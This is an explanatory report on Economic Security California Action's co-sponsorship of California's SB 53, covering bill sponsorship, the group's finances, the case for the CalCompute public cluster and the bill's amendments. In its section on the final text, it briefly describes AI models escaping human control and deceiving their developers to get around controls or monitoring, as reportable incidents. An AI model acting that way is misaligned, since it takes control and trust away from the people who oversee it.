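# Economic Security California Action and the co-sponsorship of California's SB 53

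## Who Economic Security California Action is and what a bill sponsor does

Economic Security California Action (ESCAA) is an advocacy group that campaigns in California on household income and corporate power. It was one of three outside organisations that co-sponsored Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. State Senator Scott Wiener carried the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The act requires large AI developers to publish safety information, protects employees who report serious dangers, and orders a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. ESCAA's interest in CalCompute set it apart from the other two co-sponsors, Encode and Secure AI Project, which work on AI policy itself.

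### The group and its relatives

ESCAA is the California branch of a national network of similarly named organisations. Economic Security Project is a charity, and its sister organisation, Economic Security Project Action, does the political work. The sister organisation is a "social welfare" organisation under section 501(c)(4) of the US tax code, so it can lobby without the limit that applies to charities, but its donors get no tax deduction. ESCAA is an affiliate of Economic Security Project Action, which reported in its tax return for 2024 that it launched ESCAA to champion "cash policies" and challenge corporate consolidation. The return is available through Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofit filings.

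The two national bodies share a chair, a president and an executive director. Teri Olle, ESCAA's director throughout the SB 53 campaign, also worked for both. The filings collected in ProPublica's *Economic Security Project Action Inc* list her as California campaign director as early as 2020, and by 2026 she had become vice president of states strategy.

Economic Security California Action's home page, *A bold economic agenda for the Golden State*, describes two main lines of work. The first is money for households, through guaranteed income (regular cash payments that people may spend as they choose) and tax credits for low earners. The group counts more than 30 guaranteed-income pilots in California, reaching 10,000 people, and it works with Los Angeles County to help eligible families claim credits they have missed. The second is antimonopoly policy, which covers campaigns against large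 mergers, restrictive contracts and the market power of technology companies. Some of the achievements on the page are older than the group itself. California expanded its earned income and young child tax credits in 2019, five years before Economic Security Project Action reported the group's launch, so "we" on the page must include the national organizations.

AI entered this programme through the antimonopoly work. ESCAA warns on the same page that with AI "we risk repeating the mistakes of the past" and letting a few firms entrench their power, as they did in earlier waves of technology. The group already supported public options as a remedy. A public option is a service that government offers alongside private ones without replacing them, and the group cited CalRx, the state's programme for making affordable medicines, as a model. The charity was also taking up public options and AI.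 Economic Security Project's 2024 tax filing, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, describes a fund for public options in housing, health care and child care, work on public grocery stores in Illinois, and a series of conversations with experts about AI.

Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers need to train and run AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Because capability is hard to define in law, legislators have used compute as a stand-in, setting the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. Training at that scale costs so much that few organisations can attempt it. ESCAA's central concern was that this excludes anyone who cannot pay for compute, a gap that a public option might fill.

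### What a bill sponsor does

The California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* defines a bill's sponsor as the legislator, private individual or group "who develops a measure and advocates its passage". It calls the member who introduces the bill the author, whereas in the US Congress that member is called the sponsor. A California sponsor usually comes from outside the legislature and brings an idea, and often a draft, to a legislator who agrees to be its author. Only legislators can introduce bills and vote on them. Other members who want to show support can add their names as coauthors.

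A sponsor's work continues after the bill is introduced. In *Sponsoring a Bill in the California Legislature*, Sacramento lobbyists LeBov and Micheli (2023) warn colleagues that a sponsor and its lobbyist must "effectively be an adjunct of the legislator and their staff", and that the bill becomes their responsibility. An organisation that supports a bill has no such duties and can simply register its position with a committee. The official papers on SB 53 distinguish between the two roles. The California State Assembly's committee analysis named ESCAA, Encode and Secure AI Project as sponsors and listed supporters separately, including the AI developer Anthropic. The Senate's floor analysis (California Legislature, 2025) listed the same three groups under the heading "Source".

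A bill's sponsor usually employs a lobbyist but is not necessarily one itself. California's ethics regulator, the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), explains in its *Lobbyist rules* that a lobbyist is someone paid to communicate directly with state officials to influence their decisions. ESCAA has a legislative advocate, the Legislature's term for a lobbyist, on its staff. Sponsorship does not involve giving money to the bill's author. A search of CalMatters' *Economic Security Project Action*, a database entry that combines the organisation with its affiliates, found no campaign donations, gifts or paid travel. The entry does record the group's testimony on SB 53 at hearings in March and September 2025.

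Sponsored bills are common in Sacramento and become law more often than other bills. Kroeger, in *Groups as Lawmakers* (2022), used the Legislature's bill analyses from 1993 to 2014 to find which bills had an outside sponsor. Sponsored bills made up 40% of bills introduced and over 60% of bills that became law, so they were at least 2.25 times as likely to pass as unsponsored ones (60/40 divided by 40/60). The link held when Kroeger compared bills that were alike in other measured respects. It is still weak evidence that sponsors cause bills to pass, since a group with a limited budget has every reason to pick a bill and an author with good prospects. The counts also depend on legislators naming outside sponsors. State law does not require this, but the custom is strong enough that one analysis from the 2001–02 session names the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds.

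ESCAA co-sponsored a second technology bill in the same year as SB 53. AB 325, by Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, dealt with algorithmic price fixing, in which firms avoid competing by letting shared software steer their prices, without ever meeting to agree on them. Economic Security California Action's *California Legislature Advances Bills to Democratize AI Access* (2025) described AB 325 as a ban on software that lets companies inflate the price of essentials such as housing and groceries. Olle presented the two bills as a pair, one against large companies' hold on AI and the other against secret pricing algorithms. Newsom signed AB 325 in October 2025. AB 325 has nothing to do with catastrophic risk from AI. It attracted ESCAA as a measure against concentrated economic power, and SB 53 attracted the group for much the same reason.

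### The first attempt: SB 1047

SB 53's predecessor was SB 1047, which Wiener introduced in February 2024 with ESCAA, Encode and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, as sponsors. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers.

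SB 1047 also included CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster associated with the University of California and open to startups, researchers and community groups. ESCAA put CalCompute in the headline of its announcement, *Landmark CA legislation would create ‘public cloud’ allowing equitable AI access* (2024), and presented safety testing as the other half of the bill. In the announcement, Olle argued that people with brilliant ideas in science or medicine lacked the computing power and money to pursue them. When the Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, Economic Security California Action (2024) again described CalCompute as a resource for those "who do not have hundreds of millions to invest".

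Most of the public dispute was over the safety rules. OpenAI opposed the bill, as did the AI researchers Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng and several Democratic members of Congress, while the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Critics objected to vague language and feared that compliance would favour the largest companies. In August, Wiener amended the bill to remove the penalty of perjury and a proposed state regulator, the Frontier Model Division. The Assembly then passed it 48–16, and the Senate approved the amended version 30–9.

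### The YouGov poll

While the bill sat on Newsom's desk, Economic Security Project Action commissioned a national poll and announced the result in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), with a quotation from Olle. YouGov's tables, *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), show that it interviewed 1,136 registered voters nationwide online between 11 and 13 September, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. YouGov told them that the bill would make companies test the most powerful AI systems before release. If the tests showed that someone could use a system to cause a catastrophe (the question's examples were a power-grid shutdown, financial disruption and biological weapons), the company would have to add reasonable safeguards. A company that didn't might have to answer to the state's attorney general.

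Given that description, 78% supported the bill, 12% opposed it and 10% were not sure. YouGov then asked whether Newsom should sign or reject it, without a "not sure" option, and 80% chose "sign it", which is the headline figure. Removing the "not sure" option added two points to support and eight to opposition.

The poll is good evidence that voters like the idea of safety testing when someone describes it to them in those terms. It is poorer evidence about SB 1047, because respondents heard no argument against the bill and most of them did not live in California. They also heard nothing about CalCompute, so the poll did not measure public opinion of the part that ESCAA had put first. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which polls on AI regulation, provides a useful check. After complaints about the wording of earlier surveys, its director drafted new questions with an economist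 who opposed the bill. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it* reports that more than six in ten Californian voters were still in favour. Neutral wording probably lowers support for the bill somewhat, though the two samples differ too much to say by how much, and a clear majority still supports it.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost and ignored whether they were used in high-risk settings. He argued that smaller models might be just as dangerous, and that rules aimed only at the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted regulation that could adapt as the technology changed. None of these objections concerned CalCompute, which made it easy to bring the clause back in a later bill. Newsom accepted that the state needed some safety rules, and he convened experts,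 including Li, to help California develop "workable guardrails", as quoted in a release on Wiener's California State Senate page.

### What the records show about money

Economic Security Project Action more than doubled its spending, from $1.7 million in 2023 to $3.6 million in 2024, the year of SB 1047. Its 2024 revenue was $4.6 million. Its largest programme, campaigns, cost $1.82 million, which covered the fight for child tax credits in several states as well as the launch of ESCAA and its work on SB 1047. According to the return, the whole organisation paid outside lobbyists $40,000 and spent about $135,000 on advertising. The charity is much larger, with 2024 spending of $10.2 million according to ProPublica's *Economic Security Project Inc*.

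Olle's salary shows how closely the two organisations' finances are linked. Together they paid her about $179,000 in 2024, not counting about $31,000 in other compensation. Each organisation's return lists its own share of the salary as $107,602, which is more than half the total, so one return must have the two shares reversed.

These returns end on 31 December 2024, before Wiener introduced SB 53. Spending in 2025 would appear in Cal-Access, the state's lobbying database, because organisations that hire lobbyists must report their spending every quarter. Under the rule in FPPC's *Reports by Lobbyist Employers and Persons Spending $5,000 or More*, an employer discloses the total it paid each lobbying firm in a period but does not break it down by bill, so the public records do not separate ESCAA's spending on SB 53 from its total spending.

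According to LAist, the Service Employees International Union reported spending nearly $3.4 million on lobbying in California in a single year, and the Western States Petroleum Association spent roughly half that in one quarter. The union's lobbying cost almost as much as all of Economic Security Project Action's work nationwide in 2024. Economic Security Project Action also lobbies in Washington, and federal disclosures collected by ProPublica list the child tax credit first among its issues.

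Who pays for the AI work is harder to establish. Economic Security Project Action received $4.4 million in contributions in 2024, but the public copy of its tax return omits every contributor's name, and the return does not separate gifts for AI from gifts for the group's other causes.

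## The argument for a public option in computing power

Economic Security California Action proposes that California address the cost of compute by running a computing service itself. Its *California Assembly Passes SB 53* (2025) describes the service, CalCompute, as a "public option for cloud computing infrastructure".

### What counts as a public option

In *The Global Rise of Public AI*, Sitaraman and Parek (2025) require a public option to coexist with private services and to be both funded and run by the government. A research grant does not qualify, because the scientist who receives it buys computing time from whoever sells it. Subsidies for private cloud use do not qualify either. Under India's national AI programme, for instance, companies keep ownership of more than 18,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work) and rent them out at a discount. A state monopoly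 would be publicly funded and run, but it would not qualify because customers would have no private alternative.

Japan's AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure, which is open to public researchers and companies, is a working example of a public option for computing power. CalCompute, as proposed, would also qualify. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill called for a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform" with its own expert staff.

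Sitaraman and Parek have ties to the Economic Security Project. Their paper grew out of a conference that the organization co-hosted, and they thank Olle for her comments.

### Foster's argument

Natalie Foster, president and co-founder of the Economic Security Project, made the case for CalCompute in a January 2025 commentary, CalMatters' *If California actually wants to lead on AI*. She called compute the "highway system of the AI revolution" and compared a public cluster to the US Postal Service. Her argument has four steps:

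1. Building advanced AI takes very large amounts of compute.
2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the supply.
3. This shuts out researchers, smaller companies and work in the public interest.
4. A publicly funded and publicly run cluster would open access and weaken the companies' hold.

Companies at the frontier of AI clearly need compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same arithmetic speed. By that measure, OpenAI's computing power grew from about 103,000 at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million two years later. Cheaper methods have not reduced the leading companies' demand. The usual counterexample is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built powerful models on older chips, but OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in the year DeepSeek became famous.

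The premise is weaker away from the frontier, where a good deal of useful research needs only modest equipment. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that the number of GPUs an institution had was only modestly related to how often other researchers cited its papers. Total computing speed was more strongly related to citations, but this could be partly because rich institutions also attract strong researchers. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of papers at leading language-processing conferences, reached the conclusion stated in its title.

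Foster is right that supply is concentrated, and it has become more so. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held roughly a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). But her list of three companies omits some suppliers. Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, supply OpenAI, and SpaceX now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. Developers also don't have to own chips to compete at the frontier, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute. A university could in principle rent from the same sellers, but it can't afford to on that scale.

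There is good evidence that academic AI researchers lack computing power. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of researchers had no budget for cloud computing. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI said in Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* that even the best-resourced universities usually have only a few hundred advanced GPUs.

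Nagar and Eaves (2025), in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, explain why the market won't fix this. Scientific knowledge is a public good, meaning it is hard to keep others from using it and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. A laboratory that produces it therefore earns too little from it to pay for chips. This reasoning doesn't apply to most startups, which expect to sell what they make, and Nagar and Eaves add that American startups may be able to raise private money for compute. A state that wants to include startups needs another reason to do so, or a condition on their access. The European Union's EuroHPC programme, for example, lets companies use its supercomputers if they publish their results.

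### The size of the gap in 2026

The California Senate Judiciary Committee illustrated the problem with figures from a March 2024 *Washington Post* article. Meta was aiming to acquire 350,000 GPUs, while Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68, a ratio of about 5,100 to 1. The comparison is uneven because it sets a company's target against what one university research group already had.

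Comparing a company with an entire public cluster is fairer. Ten New York universities and research institutions share Empire AI, a computing system at the University at Buffalo. Columbia University's *Empire AI* lists 192 GPUs in its first system, Alpha, which are H100s or H200s and have the same arithmetic speed. The second system, Beta, has 288 newer B200s and came fully online in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. On that measure, a B200 is 2.27 times as fast as an H200, according to SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 FP8 on GLM-5*. Empire AI is therefore equivalent to about 850 H100s (192 + 288 × 2.27).

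| Who | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Google, all chips it owned, end of 2025 | about 5 million |
| OpenAI, all chips it used, end of 2025 | about 1.74 million |
| Federal research pilot (NAIRR), 2025 | about 5,000 |
| Empire AI, August 2026 | about 850 |

OpenAI thus had about 2,000 times as much compute as Empire AI, or between 1,500 and 2,600 times given the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate. Roughly half of OpenAI's compute went to serving its users, and the half used for research and training was about 1,000 times Empire AI's total.

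Empire AI's permanent centre will narrow the gap, though perhaps not for long. It will have a capacity of up to 15 megawatts, according to Buffalo Rising's *Local Contractors Wanted for $74.5 Million Empire AI Project at UB* (2026), and should open in late summer 2028, according to University at Buffalo's *Breaking ground on Empire AI’s permanent home* (2026). OpenAI was already using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about 127 times the centre's capacity, and its power use has been tripling every year. If that continued through 2027, the ratio would be above 1,100 to 1 before the centre opened.

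### What a state cluster can and cannot do

A cluster like Empire AI can't train a frontier model in any useful time. SB 53's threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 operations. An H100 performs at most about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, so Empire AI's combined peak is about 1.7 × 10^18. Training runs fall well short of peak speed. At 40% of it, Empire AI would need nearly five years to reach the threshold, even with no other users. The research half of OpenAI's computing power could do the same work in under two days if the company could put all those chips on one run.

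Empire AI could easily train small models. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of text. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens would then need 8.4 × 10^22 operations, which a tenth of Empire AI could complete in about two weeks.

Most academic projects use less than that. Columbia University lets an approved project request an initial allocation of up to 2,000 GPU-hours on Alpha, enough to run eight GPUs for ten days. The price is 50 cents an hour, and the university pays half. SUNY's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026) reports more than 300 projects in the queue for Beta. If 300 projects shared all of Empire AI equally and ran continuously, each would get fewer than three H100-equivalents. A shared cluster is still useful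 because a researcher can take a large block of it for a short time, which is impossible with four GPUs in a laboratory.

Safety research is another good use of public computing power. Stella Biderman, who runs the nonprofit EleutherAI, told Marketplace that companies may avoid publishing findings that could expose them to regulation or lawsuits. Outsiders also can't freely experiment on the inner workings of commercial models. EleutherAI wanted to study how to keep a model from giving bioweapon instructions, so it built its own models using grants and donated cloud services.

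New York also plans to use its cluster for safety work. A new state centre at Binghamton University will draw on Empire AI's computing power, according to *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (News 12, 2026). *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026) reports that the centre will independently test frontier systems and train safety experts. Testing a finished model generally takes far less compute than training one, but even with enough compute, the centre will need developers' cooperation to examine closed models in depth.

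### Cost, ageing and the chip makers

Beta cost $40 million, and Empire AI as a whole has more than $500 million in public and private funding. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, so it will spend as much as Empire AI's entire funding in less than four days. No state will match that, and a cluster that aimed to would waste money. A public cluster is better judged by whether it produces enough research for its price.

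Federal help for a state cluster is limited. In August 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $100 million for up to ten state and regional computing hubs, but the money is for coordination, staff and training. CU Boulder tells applicants that the hubs' members must pay for all new computing equipment. Construction can also fall behind schedule. When Empire AI announced Beta, it said that its permanent centre was on schedule for completion in 2026, but completion is now expected about two years later.

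Hardware loses value quickly. A dollar bought about 2.5 times as much AI chip performance at the end of 2025 as in early 2023, according to Epoch AI. But older chips remain useful. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* found that earlier generations stayed in use for frontier training for roughly four years, and academic work is less demanding. A state can also buy in stages, as New York has done, adding newer machines while the old ones keep running. This makes the cost recurring, but a legislature that pays for a cluster only once will own an outdated one within several years.

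Nvidia made the GPUs in both Alpha and Beta. A state that builds a cluster to escape dependence on cloud companies may therefore deepen its dependence on a chip maker, a risk that Sitaraman and Parek acknowledge. They point to Dawn, a public supercomputer at Cambridge in England, whose designers chose Intel chips because Nvidia's proprietary software makes it hard to switch suppliers later. It is still unclear whether that choice will hurt Dawn's performance over time. Avoiding Nvidia also has a drawback for buyers today, because most researchers have written their software for Nvidia's chips.

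### Who gets access

Foster named Empire AI as a sign of momentum behind her proposal, but New York's system serves only its member institutions, not the entrepreneurs her proposal included. At Columbia, only people whose full-time appointments let them lead research projects may propose a project. Sitaraman and Parek accordingly class Empire AI not as a public option but as "networked collaboration", in which the state provides money and universities run the system.

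Expanding public access to computing power doesn't guarantee that it will be used evenly. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that researchers at the most research-intensive US universities made up about 71% of users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and used about three-quarters of the computing time. Smaller colleges often lack the staff to write applications and get software running on a large machine. Reserved shares of capacity would help, as would the expert support staff that SB 53 specifies. Empire AI already divides its capacity equally among institutions. But these measures don't determine who gets priority when a cancer researcher and a startup both want the same week. In 2026, a proposal on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects, still listed as open questions who may use CalCompute and who decides.

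### Helping users and changing the market

A public cluster clearly helps the people who use it. Foster's larger claim, that CalCompute would disrupt "the lock tech giants have" on compute, needs much stronger evidence. A public seller puts pressure on private ones only if it has enough capacity for their customers to switch. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, and Empire AI's 850 would be about 0.005% of that. Reaching 1% at Beta's price would cost nearly $10 billion.

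Foster's argument also has a tension between serving the users who most need the cluster and competing with private providers. She presents the cluster as a complement to those providers, for people the market has priced out. These people buy little or no cloud computing now, so their move to a public service would take almost no business from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Sitaraman and Parek argue that a public option could affect the market indirectly. A government that runs its own systems learns enough to buy and regulate AI well, and its researchers may produce tools that companies would not. Both effects are plausible but would take years to show up in the market. India's scheme might put more direct pressure on prices, because the government's discounted rates could lead other customers to demand the same. But the scheme has more than 20 times as many GPUs as Empire AI has H100-equivalents,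 and private companies own all of them.

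## How the coalition took SB 53 from introduction to signature

ESCAA sought public computing power through SB 53, which it co-sponsored with two groups chiefly concerned about dangerous AI. The bill started as a small measure on CalCompute and whistleblowers. Wiener expanded it in July 2025 to require safety disclosures, then cut it back in September after talks with the governor's staff and industry, but the CalCompute provisions barely changed.

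### The three co-sponsors

Encode, a youth-led organisation founded in California, campaigns for safe and responsible AI. Its vice president of public policy, Adam Billen, testified for the bill in September, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). He said that AI seemed to be following the same path as unregulated social media, and that Encode had just brought 20 high school and college students to Sacramento to press for legislation. Many AI companies had already promised basic safety testing and transparency, and Billen argued that SB 53 would be the first law to hold them to those promises.

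Secure AI Project set out the detailed policy case in a coalition letter, which appears in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). The letter matches the bill's safety provisions one by one to recommendations from the governor's experts and covers CalCompute only near the end. ESCAA's press statements, by contrast, usually led with CalCompute, and Olle devoted her September testimony to it.

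In April the three groups and their allies wrote a joint letter, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted its section on whistleblowers. The groups argued that researchers and engineers will probably be the first to know that a product is dangerous, but that their contracts often forbid them to disclose it. California already protects employees who report lawbreaking, and in older industries a safety hazard usually breaks some law. AI has few rules, so an employee who reports a serious danger may be reporting something legal and have no protection. The groups wanted to extend the existing protection to reports of catastrophic risks and false statements about safety. They also wanted companies to set up anonymous internal reporting channels, which OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had.

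SB 53 put its heaviest duties on the biggest developers, which largely avoided a problem that might have made an antimonopoly group wary of such an alliance. Safety rules cost money to follow, and rules that apply to every developer favour the companies that can most easily pay, as critics of SB 1047 had pointed out. ESCAA and the safety groups were also worried about the same few companies, ESCAA because of their market power and the safety groups because they managed serious risks with little outside scrutiny. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection connected the two concerns in its analysis, explaining that if hospitals and banks all depend on a handful of models, a flaw in one model can cause failures across a whole sector. CalCompute could also serve the safety groups' goals, because independent safety researchers need computing power. The three co-sponsors could therefore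 support the whole bill without agreeing on which part mattered most.

### An uncontested start

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The version that reached the Senate Judiciary Committee in April ordered a framework for CalCompute and barred developers from punishing employees who reported a "critical risk", but it did not require developers to publish anything about safety. A critical risk was one that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack, a model committing what would be a crime if a person did it, or a model escaping human control. The bill covered developers that had used at least $100 million worth of computing power to train a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model trained on broad data.

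The committee received no opposition in time for its hearing on 8 April. It passed the bill 13–0 and recommended it for the consent calendar, the list of bills that a chamber expects to pass without debate. The full Senate approved the bill 37–0 on 28 May. Wiener had left out the safety rules that made SB 1047 contentious, and few people opposed the ideas that remained.

### The working group's report and the July expansion

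The experts whom Newsom convened after his veto formed the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. The group was led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In its final report, published on 17 June 2025, the group recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose enough about their safety practices for outsiders to check them, but it did not endorse any particular bill.

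The group compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer. Developers know the most about the risks of their own models, so the group wanted them to share their risk assessments. It also recommended requiring developers to report serious incidents, letting users report them voluntarily, and having independent evaluators test models. On whistleblowers, it agreed with the co-sponsors that an action can be dangerous and violate a company's own policy without breaking any law.

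Senator Scott Wiener built these recommendations into the bill. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, dated 9 July, announced that the largest developers would have to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, and report critical safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 15 days. The changes also made political sense, because Newsom had said in his veto message that regulation must rest on evidence and science, and he would now receive a bill based on the work of experts he had chosen himself. The US Senate had also just voted 99–1 to drop a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI.

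A week later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the bill stricter by adding yearly independent audits and a 24-hour deadline for telling law enforcement about imminent threats. The audits would start in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Developers would also have to disclose whether they could shut down a model in an emergency, but SB 53, unlike SB 1047, did not require that ability. To spare small startups, the committee limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue.

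### The September cuts

On 5 September Wiener amended the bill again, this time on the Assembly floor. The changes were so large that the bill went back to the privacy committee for a second hearing. Billen told the committee that the changes came from negotiations with Newsom's administration and other interested parties.

| | April 2025 | Summer 2025 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the fullest duties | At least $100 million of training compute | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue |
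| Published safety documents | None | Required | Required, in less detail |
| Independent audits | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Highest civil penalty | None | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on serious safety risks |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 100 | More than 50 |

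The loss of the audits mattered most because, without them, the state depends mainly on a company's own disclosures and on whistleblowers to learn whether the company follows its safety rules. The September text also weakened whistleblowing by removing protections for contractors, including outside auditors and red-teamers (testers who try to make a model misbehave). Billen said the amendments brought the bill closer to the working group's recommendations, but that is hard to reconcile with the loss of the audits, since the group had stressed independent evaluation.

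Wiener also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident. The July version would have required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow whoever holds them to run it. Under the final text, a theft counts only if it results in death or injury, so this part of the definition doesn't require a company to tell the state about the theft of even a dangerous model until someone has been harmed.

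SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill then awaiting the governor's decision, had penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with the usual 15 days under SB 53.

Other changes broadened the bill. Lowering the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50 widened the definition of catastrophic risk. Developers that pass the computing threshold but earn too little to count as large would also have to publish basic information about their models.

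### What the final text requires

SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to write, publish and follow its own "frontier AI framework" instead of setting a technical safety standard. The framework explains how the company decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, protects model weights and uses outside evaluators. The company must review the framework every year and publish and justify any important change within 30 days.

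Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an existing one. For smaller companies, the report covers basics such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These confidential summaries matter because a company may use a powerful model for some time before releasing it, or never release it.

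Frontier developers of any size have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Besides physical harm, the definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* called the duty to report such deception the first of its kind in the world.

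Employees who assess or manage these risks may report violations of the law, or a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. Employers may not retaliate against them, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

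### ESCAA's advocacy in 2025

On 29 August, Economic Security California Action (ESCAA) urged legislators to pass SB 53 and AB 325, its price-fixing bill, and described CalCompute as "a public alternative to Big Tech". Two weeks later, with SB 53 about to reach Newsom, it asked him to sign the bill and called CalCompute an investment in "the American entrepreneurial spirit". In the September statement, Olle also defended the safety rules on economic grounds, arguing that innovation suffers when a few giants control a market and that fair rules encourage innovation by giving the public confidence in new technology.

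At the hearing on 11 September, Olle told the privacy committee that Stanford had 300 specialised AI chips, while Microsoft had 1.8 million. She pointed to Empire AI, where more than 200 researchers were already working on projects such as climate models and cancer diagnosis. She also said CalCompute had been the top recommendation in a report on AI by the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body.

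Her audience needed little persuading about CalCompute. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, called it "the one piece that we should all agree on", and Wiener reported that more than one California campus had asked to host it. The passages quoted from the two industry letters in the September analyses criticize other parts of the bill and do not mention CalCompute. ESCAA was promoting the least controversial part of the bill, while Encode and Secure AI Project had the harder task of defending the safety rules.

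### Supporters and opponents

In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee listed 16 supporters of SB 53, most of them small groups working on AI or privacy. By September, the Assembly committee listed more than 50. The new supporters included the California Federation of Labor Unions, the Service Employees International Union's California branch, Common Sense Media, the University of California and Anthropic.

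CalCompute probably helped attract some of these supporters. The bill gave labour representatives three of the 14 seats on the body that would plan the cluster and named the University of California as the preferred host. But the analyses do not record either group's reasons, and unions also had an interest in protecting whistleblowers.

Anthropic's support carried weight because the law would apply to it. The company told the committee that it preferred federal rules but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on them. Anthropic and several competitors already published safety frameworks, and it warned that competition could push companies to "dial back" such efforts unless the law required them. Anthropic also stood to gain from the bill, which would take it little extra effort to follow and would hold its rivals to similar standards. Its endorsement is therefore good evidence that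 companies can comply with SB 53, but weaker evidence that the law is strict enough.

No large developer testified against the bill in September. When the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked why the big platforms had taken no position, Wiener said he could not speak for them. Trade associations led the opposition. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further, and Chamber of Progress, another technology industry group, opposed it outright.

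The three associations objected that the bill regulated companies by size when it should regulate models by risk. They wrote that a small company could build a dangerous model, and gave DeepSeek as an example. The working group had also cautioned in its report against thresholds based on a developer's general characteristics. Wiener replied that few companies can afford to train models above the computing threshold and that startups should not carry the same burden as Google or Meta. His answer addresses poorer companies above the threshold, which still have some duties, but not dangerous models trained with less computing power, which the law's mandatory rules do not cover. From 2027 the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, but only the Legislature can change them.

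The associations argued that California already had strong whistleblower protections and that a special rule for one industry would cause confusion. They wrote that existing laws deliberately apply to illegal acts so that everyone knows what they cover. In April, the co-sponsors had also described existing law as limited to illegal acts, but they concluded that new protections were needed because an AI company can do something very dangerous without breaking the law. The associations' argument about vagueness was stronger. Engineers may disagree about whether an experiment poses a "specific and substantial danger", and an employee who guesses wrong could lose protection.

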